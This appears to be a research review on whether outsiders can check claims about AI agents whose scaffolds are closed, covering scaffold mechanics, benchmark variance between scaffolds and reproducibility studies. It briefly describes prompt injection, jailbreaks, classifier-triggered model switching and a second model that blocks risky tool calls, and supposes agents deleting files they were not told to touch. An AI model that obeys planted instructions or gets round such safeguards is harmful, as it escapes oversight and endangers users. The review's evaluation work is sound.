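# Can outsiders verify claims about AI agents when the scaffold is closed?

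## Agents, scaffolds and the claims made about them

An AI agent is a system that uses a trained model to work through a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or filling in forms on a website. The model is the network that turns input text or images into output. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the software that builds the model's input at each step, runs tools, retries, checks results and ends the run. Many engineers call the scaffold a harness, but an evaluation harness is a separate program that gives tasks to a finished agent and marks the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming. Their scaffolds range from that of mini-SWE-agent, an academic baseline with a core of roughly 100 lines, to that of OpenAI's Codex, with about 1.1 million lines.

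Companies make two kinds of claim about their agents. A capability claim states what an agent can do, usually as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A safety claim states what an agent does not do, or that a safeguard works. Outsiders who want to check either kind cannot read the scaffold of most products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and classed 23 as fully closed. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

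### One run, step by step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces a run of Codex using the request "Can you fix the TypeError in main.py?" Codex suits the purpose because OpenAI publishes its code.

The user's request comes nearly last in the model's first input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, lists what comes before it: a system message, the definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of the folders the agent may write to and the commands that need permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the working directory. All of this makes up the context, the text the model receives for a single response. The model keeps nothing from one response to the next. Each time, it has only what the scaffold gives it, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang,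 Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The model's first output is a request to run a command that prints main.py. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's text to the context. Next the model outputs a patch for line 42, which the scaffold applies, and then a request to run the program's tests. Each of these is a tool call, and the model can use only the tools the scaffold offers. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the code of 13 open scaffolds and counted between 0 and 37 tools in each. Aider has none. The user picks the files, and the scaffold extracts edits from the model's text. Mini-SWE-agent has one, a command shell. The scaffold also controls what the model gets back from a tool. In one configuration of Agentless, another open system, the scaffold answers every edit with the same hard-coded message that the edit succeeded.

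In the Codex example, the tests print so much text that the history outgrows the model's context window, the limited amount of input it can accept. The scaffold then has to shorten the history, a step engineers call compaction. Depending on what the scaffold drops, the agent may lose details of the test failures that it needs to finish the repair, or lose track of a fix it had already decided on. Tirmazi and colleagues also put a list of 15,000 items through Anthropic's compaction service, stating in advance that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. The test is harsh, since a coding session is not a list of arbitrary items, but it shows that compaction can lose information even when the instructions specify what matters.

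Scaffolds start compaction at different points. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that compaction starts at about 80% of the context window in the version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that it used, and at about 90% in Codex. In the recorded sessions behind *TraceLab* (2026), only 9.7% had any compaction, but those that did averaged 3.7 compactions each.

When tests fail, Codex passes the output back to the model and the loop continues. Aider's scaffold runs the tests itself after an edit and sends the model any errors, up to a fixed number of rounds. Agentless instead generates 20 candidate patches independently by default and selects one by majority vote. Moatless Tools builds a tree of partial attempts, scores them from −100 to +100, and picks the best finished one. In every case the user can end up with one patch and can't tell from it how many others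 the scaffold discarded.

A run also needs a rule for when to stop. Codex stops when the model's output contains no further tool call. Mini-SWE-agent adds limits on cost and the number of steps. OpenHands, an open platform, checks for five patterns of getting stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps producing the same error. The open-source agent Hermes has a check that can prevent the run from ending. The transcript is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did during the run.

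The model itself can change during a run. According to R&D World (2026), a run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety classifier (a program that flags risky content) fires. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. R&D World attributes the gap to the switches.

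### What a closed scaffold hides

A closed scaffold is one whose code, prompts or settings outsiders cannot read, though they may be able to use it. Scaffolds can be closed to different degrees, and even an open product like Codex has closed parts. By Bolin's account, OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message. The server returns the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers, as a summary plus an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt. The service that compacts long histories also returns an encrypted item. A user who runs the published code on their own machine and saves everything therefore still has an incomplete transcript.

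Outsiders know less about a fully closed product. They may see neither the standing instructions nor the full list of tools. Undisclosed retries are worse, because a tester who receives one answer cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or was chosen from twenty. The company may also use versions internally that it never publishes.

The source code available to outsiders changes over time. Staufer and colleagues counted Google's Gemini CLI among the seven agents with an open scaffold or framework, but in May 2026 Google announced its successor, Antigravity CLI, which ships without published source. Outsiders have gained access to Claude Code's source, though not because Anthropic licensed it openly. Rombaut's study excluded Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program. Barbaste and colleagues could include it only because a copy of the source was circulating after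 an exposure in March 2026, and they warn that the product on sale in July may differ.

### Why developers keep scaffolds closed

The commercial reason for keeping scaffolds closed is plausible, since they take a lot of engineering and a rival who can read one can copy it. After the March exposure, a community project called Claw Code rebuilt Claude Code's architecture in two other programming languages and drew about 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days. In June, SpaceX announced a $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a closed coding agent. That price covers much more than a scaffold, but such a company can be expected to treat its code as valuable.

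Security gives developers some reason to keep a scaffold closed. Agents read web pages and files that strangers wrote, and attackers plant instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. An attacker who could read the exact rules for approving a command could test attacks against them in private. Yet at least one large developer, OpenAI, publishes such rules. Rombaut found in the Codex code that a second model scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls above 80.

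The argument that disclosure enables misuse is strongest for safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards keep the general public from the model's most dangerous uses, and a detailed description of them would help people get around them.

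In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that companies have legitimate grounds to keep many such details confidential, but conclude that independent experts should see them under confidentiality protections. That seems right, but it is hard to see how trade secrets, security or misuse could justify withholding the number of attempts behind a score, or the version of the product that produced it.

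### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim about an agent is a benchmark score. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks from public code repositories. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. An outsider who cannot obtain the developer's scaffold may substitute another, but is then measuring a different agent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, has seen scores move by up to 15 points when only the scaffold changed. It considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but thinks that measuring a model's best performance requires leading products such as Claude Code.

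Scores also depend on the marking rules. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14 percent overall when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the prompts that Fable 5 refused, and 74 percent when refusals counted as failures. A developer may also have fitted its system to the public tasks. The usual guard against that is a hidden test set, made up of tasks the developer never sees.

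Claims about bad behaviour are usually rates. Suppose a company states that its agent deletes files it had no instruction to touch in fewer than one run in 1,000. The statement means little until someone specifies the tasks, the agent's permissions and who decides what counts as a deletion. Checking it also takes many runs. If an event has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/1,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs, so a tester needs about that many runs without such a deletion to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. Those runs have to resemble real use. Outsiders seldom have a published figure to start from. Of the 30 agents in the index, only four had their own system card, which is a developer's report on its tests of that agent and not just of the model inside it.

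Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) of critical severity. One successful attack would show that the safeguard can fail, but no number of failed attacks can show that it never will. The strength of the claim therefore depends on who searched, for how long, what they knew about the defences, and where the company draws the line for "critical".

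The last kind of claim is usually implicit. When a company quotes a test result to sell a product, it implies that it tested that same product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents how this can become false. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle, but a bug made the scaffold clear it again on every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. The update says that the API, the interface through which other software calls the model directly, was unaffected, so someone who tested only the model through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests also failed to reproduce the problems at first, partly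 because of an experiment running only inside the company, and it now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

### Ways of checking and degrees of access

Reproducing a result means that a different team obtains it again using at least some of the authors' artifacts, which are the code, data and settings behind the published result. Some computer science conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee tries to run a paper's artifacts and awards badges. A tester who runs a closed agent on the developer's published tasks comes close to reproduction, but cannot read the main artifact.

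Reimplementing a system means writing it again from its description, without the original code. If the new version falls short of the claimed results, the claim may be false or the description may have left out something important, and outsiders can't determine which from the failure alone. A successful reimplementation shows that the method can work, but not that the company's product does what the company says.

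In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party gets extensive but secure access to information that a developer keeps private. The auditor uses it to check rigorously whether what the developer says about safety and security is true, and how well its systems and practices measure up to the standards that apply to them. An auditor does not have to rebuild anything and can use evidence that a rerun would not produce, such as internal records and staff interviews.

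All of these depend on access. Black-box access is permission only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is permission to inspect the model's weights, the scaffold's code, or both. Sealed access lets an evaluator run or query a system without being able to read or copy it. With agents, it is useful to ask which part a label refers to, since every user of Codex, for example, has white-box access to most of the scaffold but only black-box access to the model.

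Outsiders can make some checks without reading the code. An attestation, for example, is a signed statement of which software ran and what it produced, made by a party or device the developer does not control. Attestations for Claude Code could have shown users that the program had changed on March 26, but users would still have needed tests to find out that it had got worse.

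## How far an agent's score depends on its scaffold

An outsider who cannot get a developer's scaffold can often still buy API access to the model. The obvious first check is to run the same tasks with that model in a substitute scaffold and compare the scores. How useful the comparison is depends on how much of a score comes from the scaffold, and published estimates range from almost none of it to almost all of it.

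### Dividing a score between model and scaffold

Zhang and colleagues write the score of model M in scaffold H as B(M,H). Anyone who runs several models in several scaffolds gets a grid of such scores, and can divide the variance of the grid (the average squared distance of the scores from their overall mean) into three parts:

Var[B(M,H)] = model part + scaffold part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores, with each average taken over all the scaffolds. The scaffold part is calculated the same way, from each scaffold's average over all the models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because some model-scaffold pairs do better or worse than the two averages predict.

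Their own experiment ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories, in three scaffolds written for the purpose. The minimal scaffold has no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one compresses the context and retries failed tool calls. The full one also checks the model's work at every step and can roll back to an earlier state. Each model ran twice in each scaffold, and the grid shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

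| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average scores range from 53.2 to 63.2 across scaffolds, but only from 57.2 to 59.0 across models. Based on the averages alone, GLM-5.1 would score 63.2 in the full scaffold. It scored 65.5, and the extra 2.3 points are attributed to the interaction between model and scaffold. Across all combinations of the two, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in scores, the model for 3%, and their interaction for 9%, some of which is noise between runs.

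Zhang and colleagues instead summarise the grid as a ratio. The variance across scaffolds within one model is on average 7.8 times the variance across models within one scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies a similar split to medical tasks, points out that the interaction between model and scaffold contributes to both averages, and so reports it separately.

The interaction between model and scaffold should be reported separately because it determines whether a ranking of models holds when the scaffold changes. With no interaction, every scaffold would put the models in the same order. In this grid, two models swapped places in six of the nine possible comparisons. But three of those swaps depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs, so I would not rely on the count.

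### Studies that found large effects

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standard scaffold for that benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard kept by the company Morph. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9 points that separated the best and worst of the leaderboard's six leading models in SEAL. But this comparison wasn't designed as an experiment. Different teams built the two scaffolds, which differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores which difference produced the gap.

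The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) deliberately runs the same models in different scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used a scaffold that earlier researchers had written for those tasks. On three they also tried a generalist scaffold of their own. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of research papers.

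Zhang and colleagues list some very large gaps on the leaderboard. When the generalist scaffold replaced the specialised one on SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. A gap of 34 points is 17 tasks out of 50, too many to attribute to chance. But the gap may reflect a poorly matched scaffold as much as the effect of scaffolds in general. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who reanalysed the HAL data, explain that the generalist scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is.

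*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered, controlled comparison of five models and three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts planned per question. The scaffolds were a plain loop of reasoning and acting, a design that writes a plan and then executes it, and a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score varied across scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The plain loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loop's design from the effect of the tool.

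A much smaller experiment used τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in all four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, once on each of the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o's average reward was 0.667 in the tool-calling scaffold and 0.400 in the react scaffold, a difference of 0.267, or four tasks. When the team reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool calling and changed nothing, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Noise alone can therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest one between scaffolds. None of the differences between scaffolds for the same model is statistically significant, and the team offers them only as estimates. The best sign that the scaffolds matter here is that react scored lowest of the four for all three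 models.

The same team found a case in which the model made no difference. ComtradeBench, which some of the team had helped build, tests agents on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. A simple script with no language model had scored 96.8 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, against 97.5 for two frontier models. On one task, seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical data. When the researchers handed the scaffold's decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1.

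### When the order changes

A scaffold can lift every model's score without changing their order, and it can also change the order while the average stays put. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how well the order holds. Their inter-scaffold reliability takes two scaffolds at random and gives them the same models and the same *n* tasks:

ρ = (V_model + V_task×model / n) / (V_model + V_task×model / n + V_model×scaffold + V_rest / n)

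V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models. V_task×model is the variance from models being good at different tasks, V_model×scaffold is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and V_rest is the remaining variance, including chance. A value near 1 means the two scaffolds rank the models alike, while a value near 0 means the ranking in one doesn't help predict the ranking in the other. The formula omits a scaffold's average effect because raising every model's score equally doesn't change their order.

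Hardy and colleagues fitted this to 29,923 runs from HAL. Reliability ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. Both estimates are imprecise because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues had seen the problem directly on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialised scaffold usually gives higher scores, but the models stay in much the same order.

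### Studies that found small effects

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which left 642, and ran three open models on all of them in three general-purpose scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffold, and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Only Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied much, scoring 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction for 0.4%. The other 65% was variation between attempts that none of these explains.

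The grid took 5,778 runs, nearly as many as Starace's. Other studies have found similar results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a comparison called Exgentic, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent's design did.

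The scaffold can greatly change what an agent costs to run. In Vats and Golev's runs, scaffolds differed by a factor of up to 40 in how many tokens they used per solved task (tokens are the units of text that models process and developers bill for). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Outsiders therefore need the developer's scaffold to check a claim about running costs, even where they might not need it to check a claim about accuracy.

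METR, an independent evaluator, has run the most direct test of whether an outsider's scaffold can stand in for a company's own. METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. It normally uses two general scaffolds of its own. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign of the large advantage that readers had suspected the companies' specialised products would have over these scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%.

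METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, as if a user were present. METR also admits that it adapted the two products only roughly, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better in it.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the percentages are shares of different totals. Dan and colleagues count single attempts, which either succeed or fail, and most of the variation among them comes from task difficulty and luck. Zhang and colleagues' grid contains averages over 100 tasks, which smooth out much of both. When the same split is applied to the nine averages from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model accounts for about 80% of the variance and the interaction between model and scaffold for 11%. The scaffold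 accounts for 9%, compared with 0.3% when the same data are analyzed as single attempts.

The overall variance of the nine averages is almost the same in the two grids, at 18 and 19 squared percentage points, so the remaining gap between 9% and 88% comes from what the researchers chose to vary. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which more or less guaranteed a small share for the model, and scaffolds that ranged from deliberately bare to fully equipped. Dan and colleagues included one model that was clearly weaker than the other two, and used three finished tools that people work with every day. Both results can be right, because the scaffold's share of the variance depends on which models and scaffolds are in the grid.

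The scaffold's effect also depends on the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve around 96 or 97% of the repaired tasks, so even a perfect scaffold could add only 3 or 4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, and Inkling between 21 and 32. Dan and colleagues had also cut off the network, so better web tools could not improve a scaffold's score. The scaffold probably matters most for tasks on websites. SeeAct, for instance, works from screenshots, so the scaffold determines what the model can see of a page, whereas a coding model with a command shell can reach nearly everything it needs.

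Zhang, Motaali and colleagues attribute 2.9% of the variance on τ-bench to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model, counting single attempts as Dan and colleagues do. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model accounted for more of the variance than the scaffold. But the τ-bench grid has only 180 runs, so chance alone would give the scaffold a share of around 1%. I trust the larger SWE-Bench Pro V2 study more on this point, at least for coding.

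It is unclear whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve. Epoch AI thinks they have the largest effect on weaker models, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, includes figures that fit this view. On software tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% across open scaffolds, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. Starace predicted the same pattern for GAIA but did not find it. On the harder questions, with the spoiled runs excluded, the strongest Claude model depended most on its scaffold.

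Most of these studies don't measure the gap that matters to an outsider, between the closed product and the best available substitute. SWE-Bench Pro V2 included no closed scaffold in its comparison, and it gives no results in other scaffolds for the models it ran in Claude Code and Codex. In the two direct measurements for Opus 4.5, Claude Code led by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but had no detectable advantage on METR's tasks. According to the survey, developers' own scores are usually 2 to 4 points higher than the best open ones, though differences in model version and settings confound at least some of those comparisons.

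The lead may grow. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company can train its model inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to suit the model, which outsiders cannot do. They cannot show that this has happened, but they note that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard.

### What a substitute can show

Suppose a developer reports a score for model M in a closed scaffold, and an outsider runs M on the same tasks in a substitute scaffold H′ and gets a score of B(M,H′). The best score M could get in any scaffold is then at least B(M,H′), subject to sampling error and provided that H′ contains no leaked answers. For example, someone with only the SEAL result could have correctly said that Opus 4.5 can solve about 46% of SWE-bench Pro.

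The same person would have been wrong to call the 55.4% false, because a lower score in a substitute scaffold does not refute the developer's claim. The missing points may come from the closed scaffold or from faults in the substitute. For example, two of the three scaffolds in Dan and colleagues' comparison would not install on some of the task images until the team patched them. Holding the model fixed also takes care. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind an API without notice, and Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on τ-bench differed by 23 points between two kinds of API.

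A shortfall can still be some evidence against the developer's claim if the outsider first tests the substitute scaffold on a few agents whose scaffolds are open, to see how close it comes to their published scores. If it usually comes within three points but falls twenty short on the closed agent, the outsider has reason to ask the developer for an explanation. The claim may still be true, since the gaps on HAL show that large differences can have innocent explanations.

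If the model matches or beats the reported score with an outsider's substitute scaffold, the outsider has confirmed that the model is capable of that score. The product may still perform worse, because a company can ship a worse scaffold than the outsider's or make a good one worse, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

Claims that one agent beats another are even harder for an outsider to check with a substitute scaffold. Hardy and colleagues compared how reliably HAL's benchmarks rank complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, with how reliably they rank the models alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding more tasks barely improves the reliability of model rankings. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes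 from having tried so few scaffolds. An outsider who can run the closed products, even without reading their scaffolds, is therefore much better placed to check a ranking than one who can run only the models.

Some safety claims are that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Outsiders can test such a claim with a substitute scaffold, because one clear success in any scaffold refutes it. A failure proves little, as with a low score, because the model might have succeeded in a better scaffold.

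A substitute scaffold does not test a safety claim that rests on the original scaffold's own safeguards. For example, Codex has a second model that blocks risky tool calls, and running its main model in mini-SWE-agent removes that safeguard. If the main model then deletes files it should have left alone, Codex might have stopped it, and a run without deletions does not show whether the safeguard works.

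Claims about the model's own good behaviour fall somewhere in between. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against assuming that a model's answers to safety questions predict what an agent built on it will do, partly because a scaffold feeds the model far longer and more complicated inputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how scores on safety benchmarks change with the scaffold. The average effect was small, but the benchmark-specific effect was about three times as large. An outsider who finds that a substitute scaffold makes no difference on one safety test therefore has little reason to assume the same of another.

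## How often published systems could be rebuilt by others

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on a substitute scaffold can try to get the original code or recreate it. There is little data on how often either works for closed agents, but computer scientists have measured this for systems in their field's research papers. Confirming a published result means asking for the code, receiving it, building it (turning the source code into a working program), running it and getting the reported number, and attempts fail at each of these steps.

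### Asking for the code and building it

In 2012 two computer scientists, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, thought they could defeat a method described in a security paper. They asked its authors for the prototype and got no answer. They then tried to reimplement the system, but the paper used an undefined variable and contained a formula whose parts did not fit together. When they asked about these problems, one author replied but remembered little of the work. The authors' university could not find the code and wanted $2,263.66 to search for and release the authors' emails.

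Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, then measured how common such trouble was. They started with 601 papers, mostly from 2012, in eight conferences and five journals of the computing society ACM. They dropped papers that needed unusual hardware or whose results did not rest on code, and some others so that no author would get more than one request. That left 402 papers, the denominator that Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015) give in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*. Their assistants looked for code through the paper, the authors' websites and public repositories, then emailed every author whose address they could find, and sent a reminder. They did not count code as obtained if it was partial or arrived more than two months after the request, or if an author only promised to send it soon or asked them to sign a non-disclosure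 agreement.

One assistant then had 30 minutes to build each system. If that failed, another tried with no time limit. They obtained and built the code for 32.3% of the 402 papers within 30 minutes, and for 48.3% counting the second attempts. Including systems whose authors said the code would build with reasonable effort raises the figure to 54.0%. Because 59.5% of authors answered the survey, that figure might have been higher with more responses. The team did not check whether any of the programs reproduced the published results.

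Authors who turned down a request gave many reasons. Some said that their code was too untidy, or that they had never meant to release it. One had lost the only student who could operate the prototype, and another had lost three disks in a simultaneous crash. One group had stopped sharing because helping outsiders took more time than its own research. Others cited privacy, or a commercial product underneath their system. One respondent, whose code belonged to a company, suggested reimplementing it. Ownership and security are also the usual reasons for closing a scaffold. Much of the rest was neglect, which probably explains fewer closed scaffolds, because a company that sells an agent is unlikely to have lost the code.

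Even when authors share code, it may not be the version used for the paper. Of 177 authors who answered a question about this, 83.1% said the two versions were the same apart from minor bug fixes. Another 12.4% said they could still supply the version used for the paper, and 4.5% said they could not.

Sharing artifacts was still the exception in computer systems research in 2017. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* (Frachtenberg, 2022) found that 722 of 2,439 papers from that year had released or promised an artifact, and that 47 of those 722 apparently never released it. In machine learning, *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which calls for better checks on published experiments, reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences it studied, after generally rising for years.

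### From code that runs to results that match

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, went further and compared results. They collected every paper they could find that used machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Of these 744 papers, 298 (40%) had code. The team followed each artifact's instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems, and trained models for up to ten hours where necessary. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

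Of the 298 artifacts, 44% ran, but only 20% reproduced the published results. Another 4% gave different results, and most of the others that ran lacked something the team needed for a comparison, such as parameters or output files. Out of every 100 papers, about 40 had code, 18 had code that ran, and 8 had code that reproduced the published results.

The most common problem was with other software that the code depended on. Authors often had not recorded which versions they used, and some versions no longer installed. Many artifacts lacked files, and one had more than 70 files but no instructions for running them. One paper claimed that its design improved performance, but its code printed only the word "DONE!". The share of papers with code did not differ significantly before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences set up an artifact evaluation committee. However, artifacts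 that the committee had evaluated seemed to work more often.

### Rebuilding without the authors' code

A closed scaffold is most like a paper whose code outsiders cannot use. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He did not look at the original code even where it existed, and he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reimplementing its method successfully.

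Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A speed-up only had to be of the same order of magnitude, so 300-fold was enough to confirm a reported 700-fold. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these rules he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5% of those he tried.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success. Readability, defined as the number of times he had to read the paper before he had a complete implementation, had the strongest association. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading, but this is weak evidence because he counted readings during the attempt, and he would have reread a paper more often if he was having trouble with it. He had more success with papers that stated their hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training) and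 with papers that had more tables, perhaps because a table gives an exact number to aim at. He had less success with papers that had long algorithms, and he never reproduced one that needed a cluster of computers. He worked without the original code, and whether it had been released made no significant difference to his success.

Replies from authors were associated with a much larger difference in reproduction rates. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, or 85%, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Comparing the 85% with the overall rate of 63.5%, as Hicsonmez and colleagues do, understates the difference, because the 50 papers were probably harder than average. Raff's totals imply that he reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, or 68%, but only 23 of the 50 whose authors he did. He presumably wrote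 mostly when he was stuck. The replies may not explain the whole difference, since a reply could also have made him try harder, and authors who answer questions may write clearer papers. But even if the true effect were only a quarter as large, it would matter a great deal.

AI agents have since made reimplementation much easier. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in. The agents never saw the papers, their code or their results. The three best agents estimated effects with the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time, and within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. An automated comparison of the old and new code attributed most errors to incomplete or incorrect descriptions of methods in the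 papers, and fewer to the agents.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) began a larger and rougher effort, inviting people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from a leading machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later disproved some of the claimed falsifications. Agents can therefore attempt many reproductions quickly, but someone still has to check the attempts for errors.

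### What a failed attempt shows

The success rates in the three main studies look odd side by side.

| Study | Papers | Whose code | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | 402 | Authors' | It builds | 48.3% |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 744 | Authors' | It gives the published result | 8% |
| Raff | 255 | Raff's own | It confirms most claims | 63.5% |

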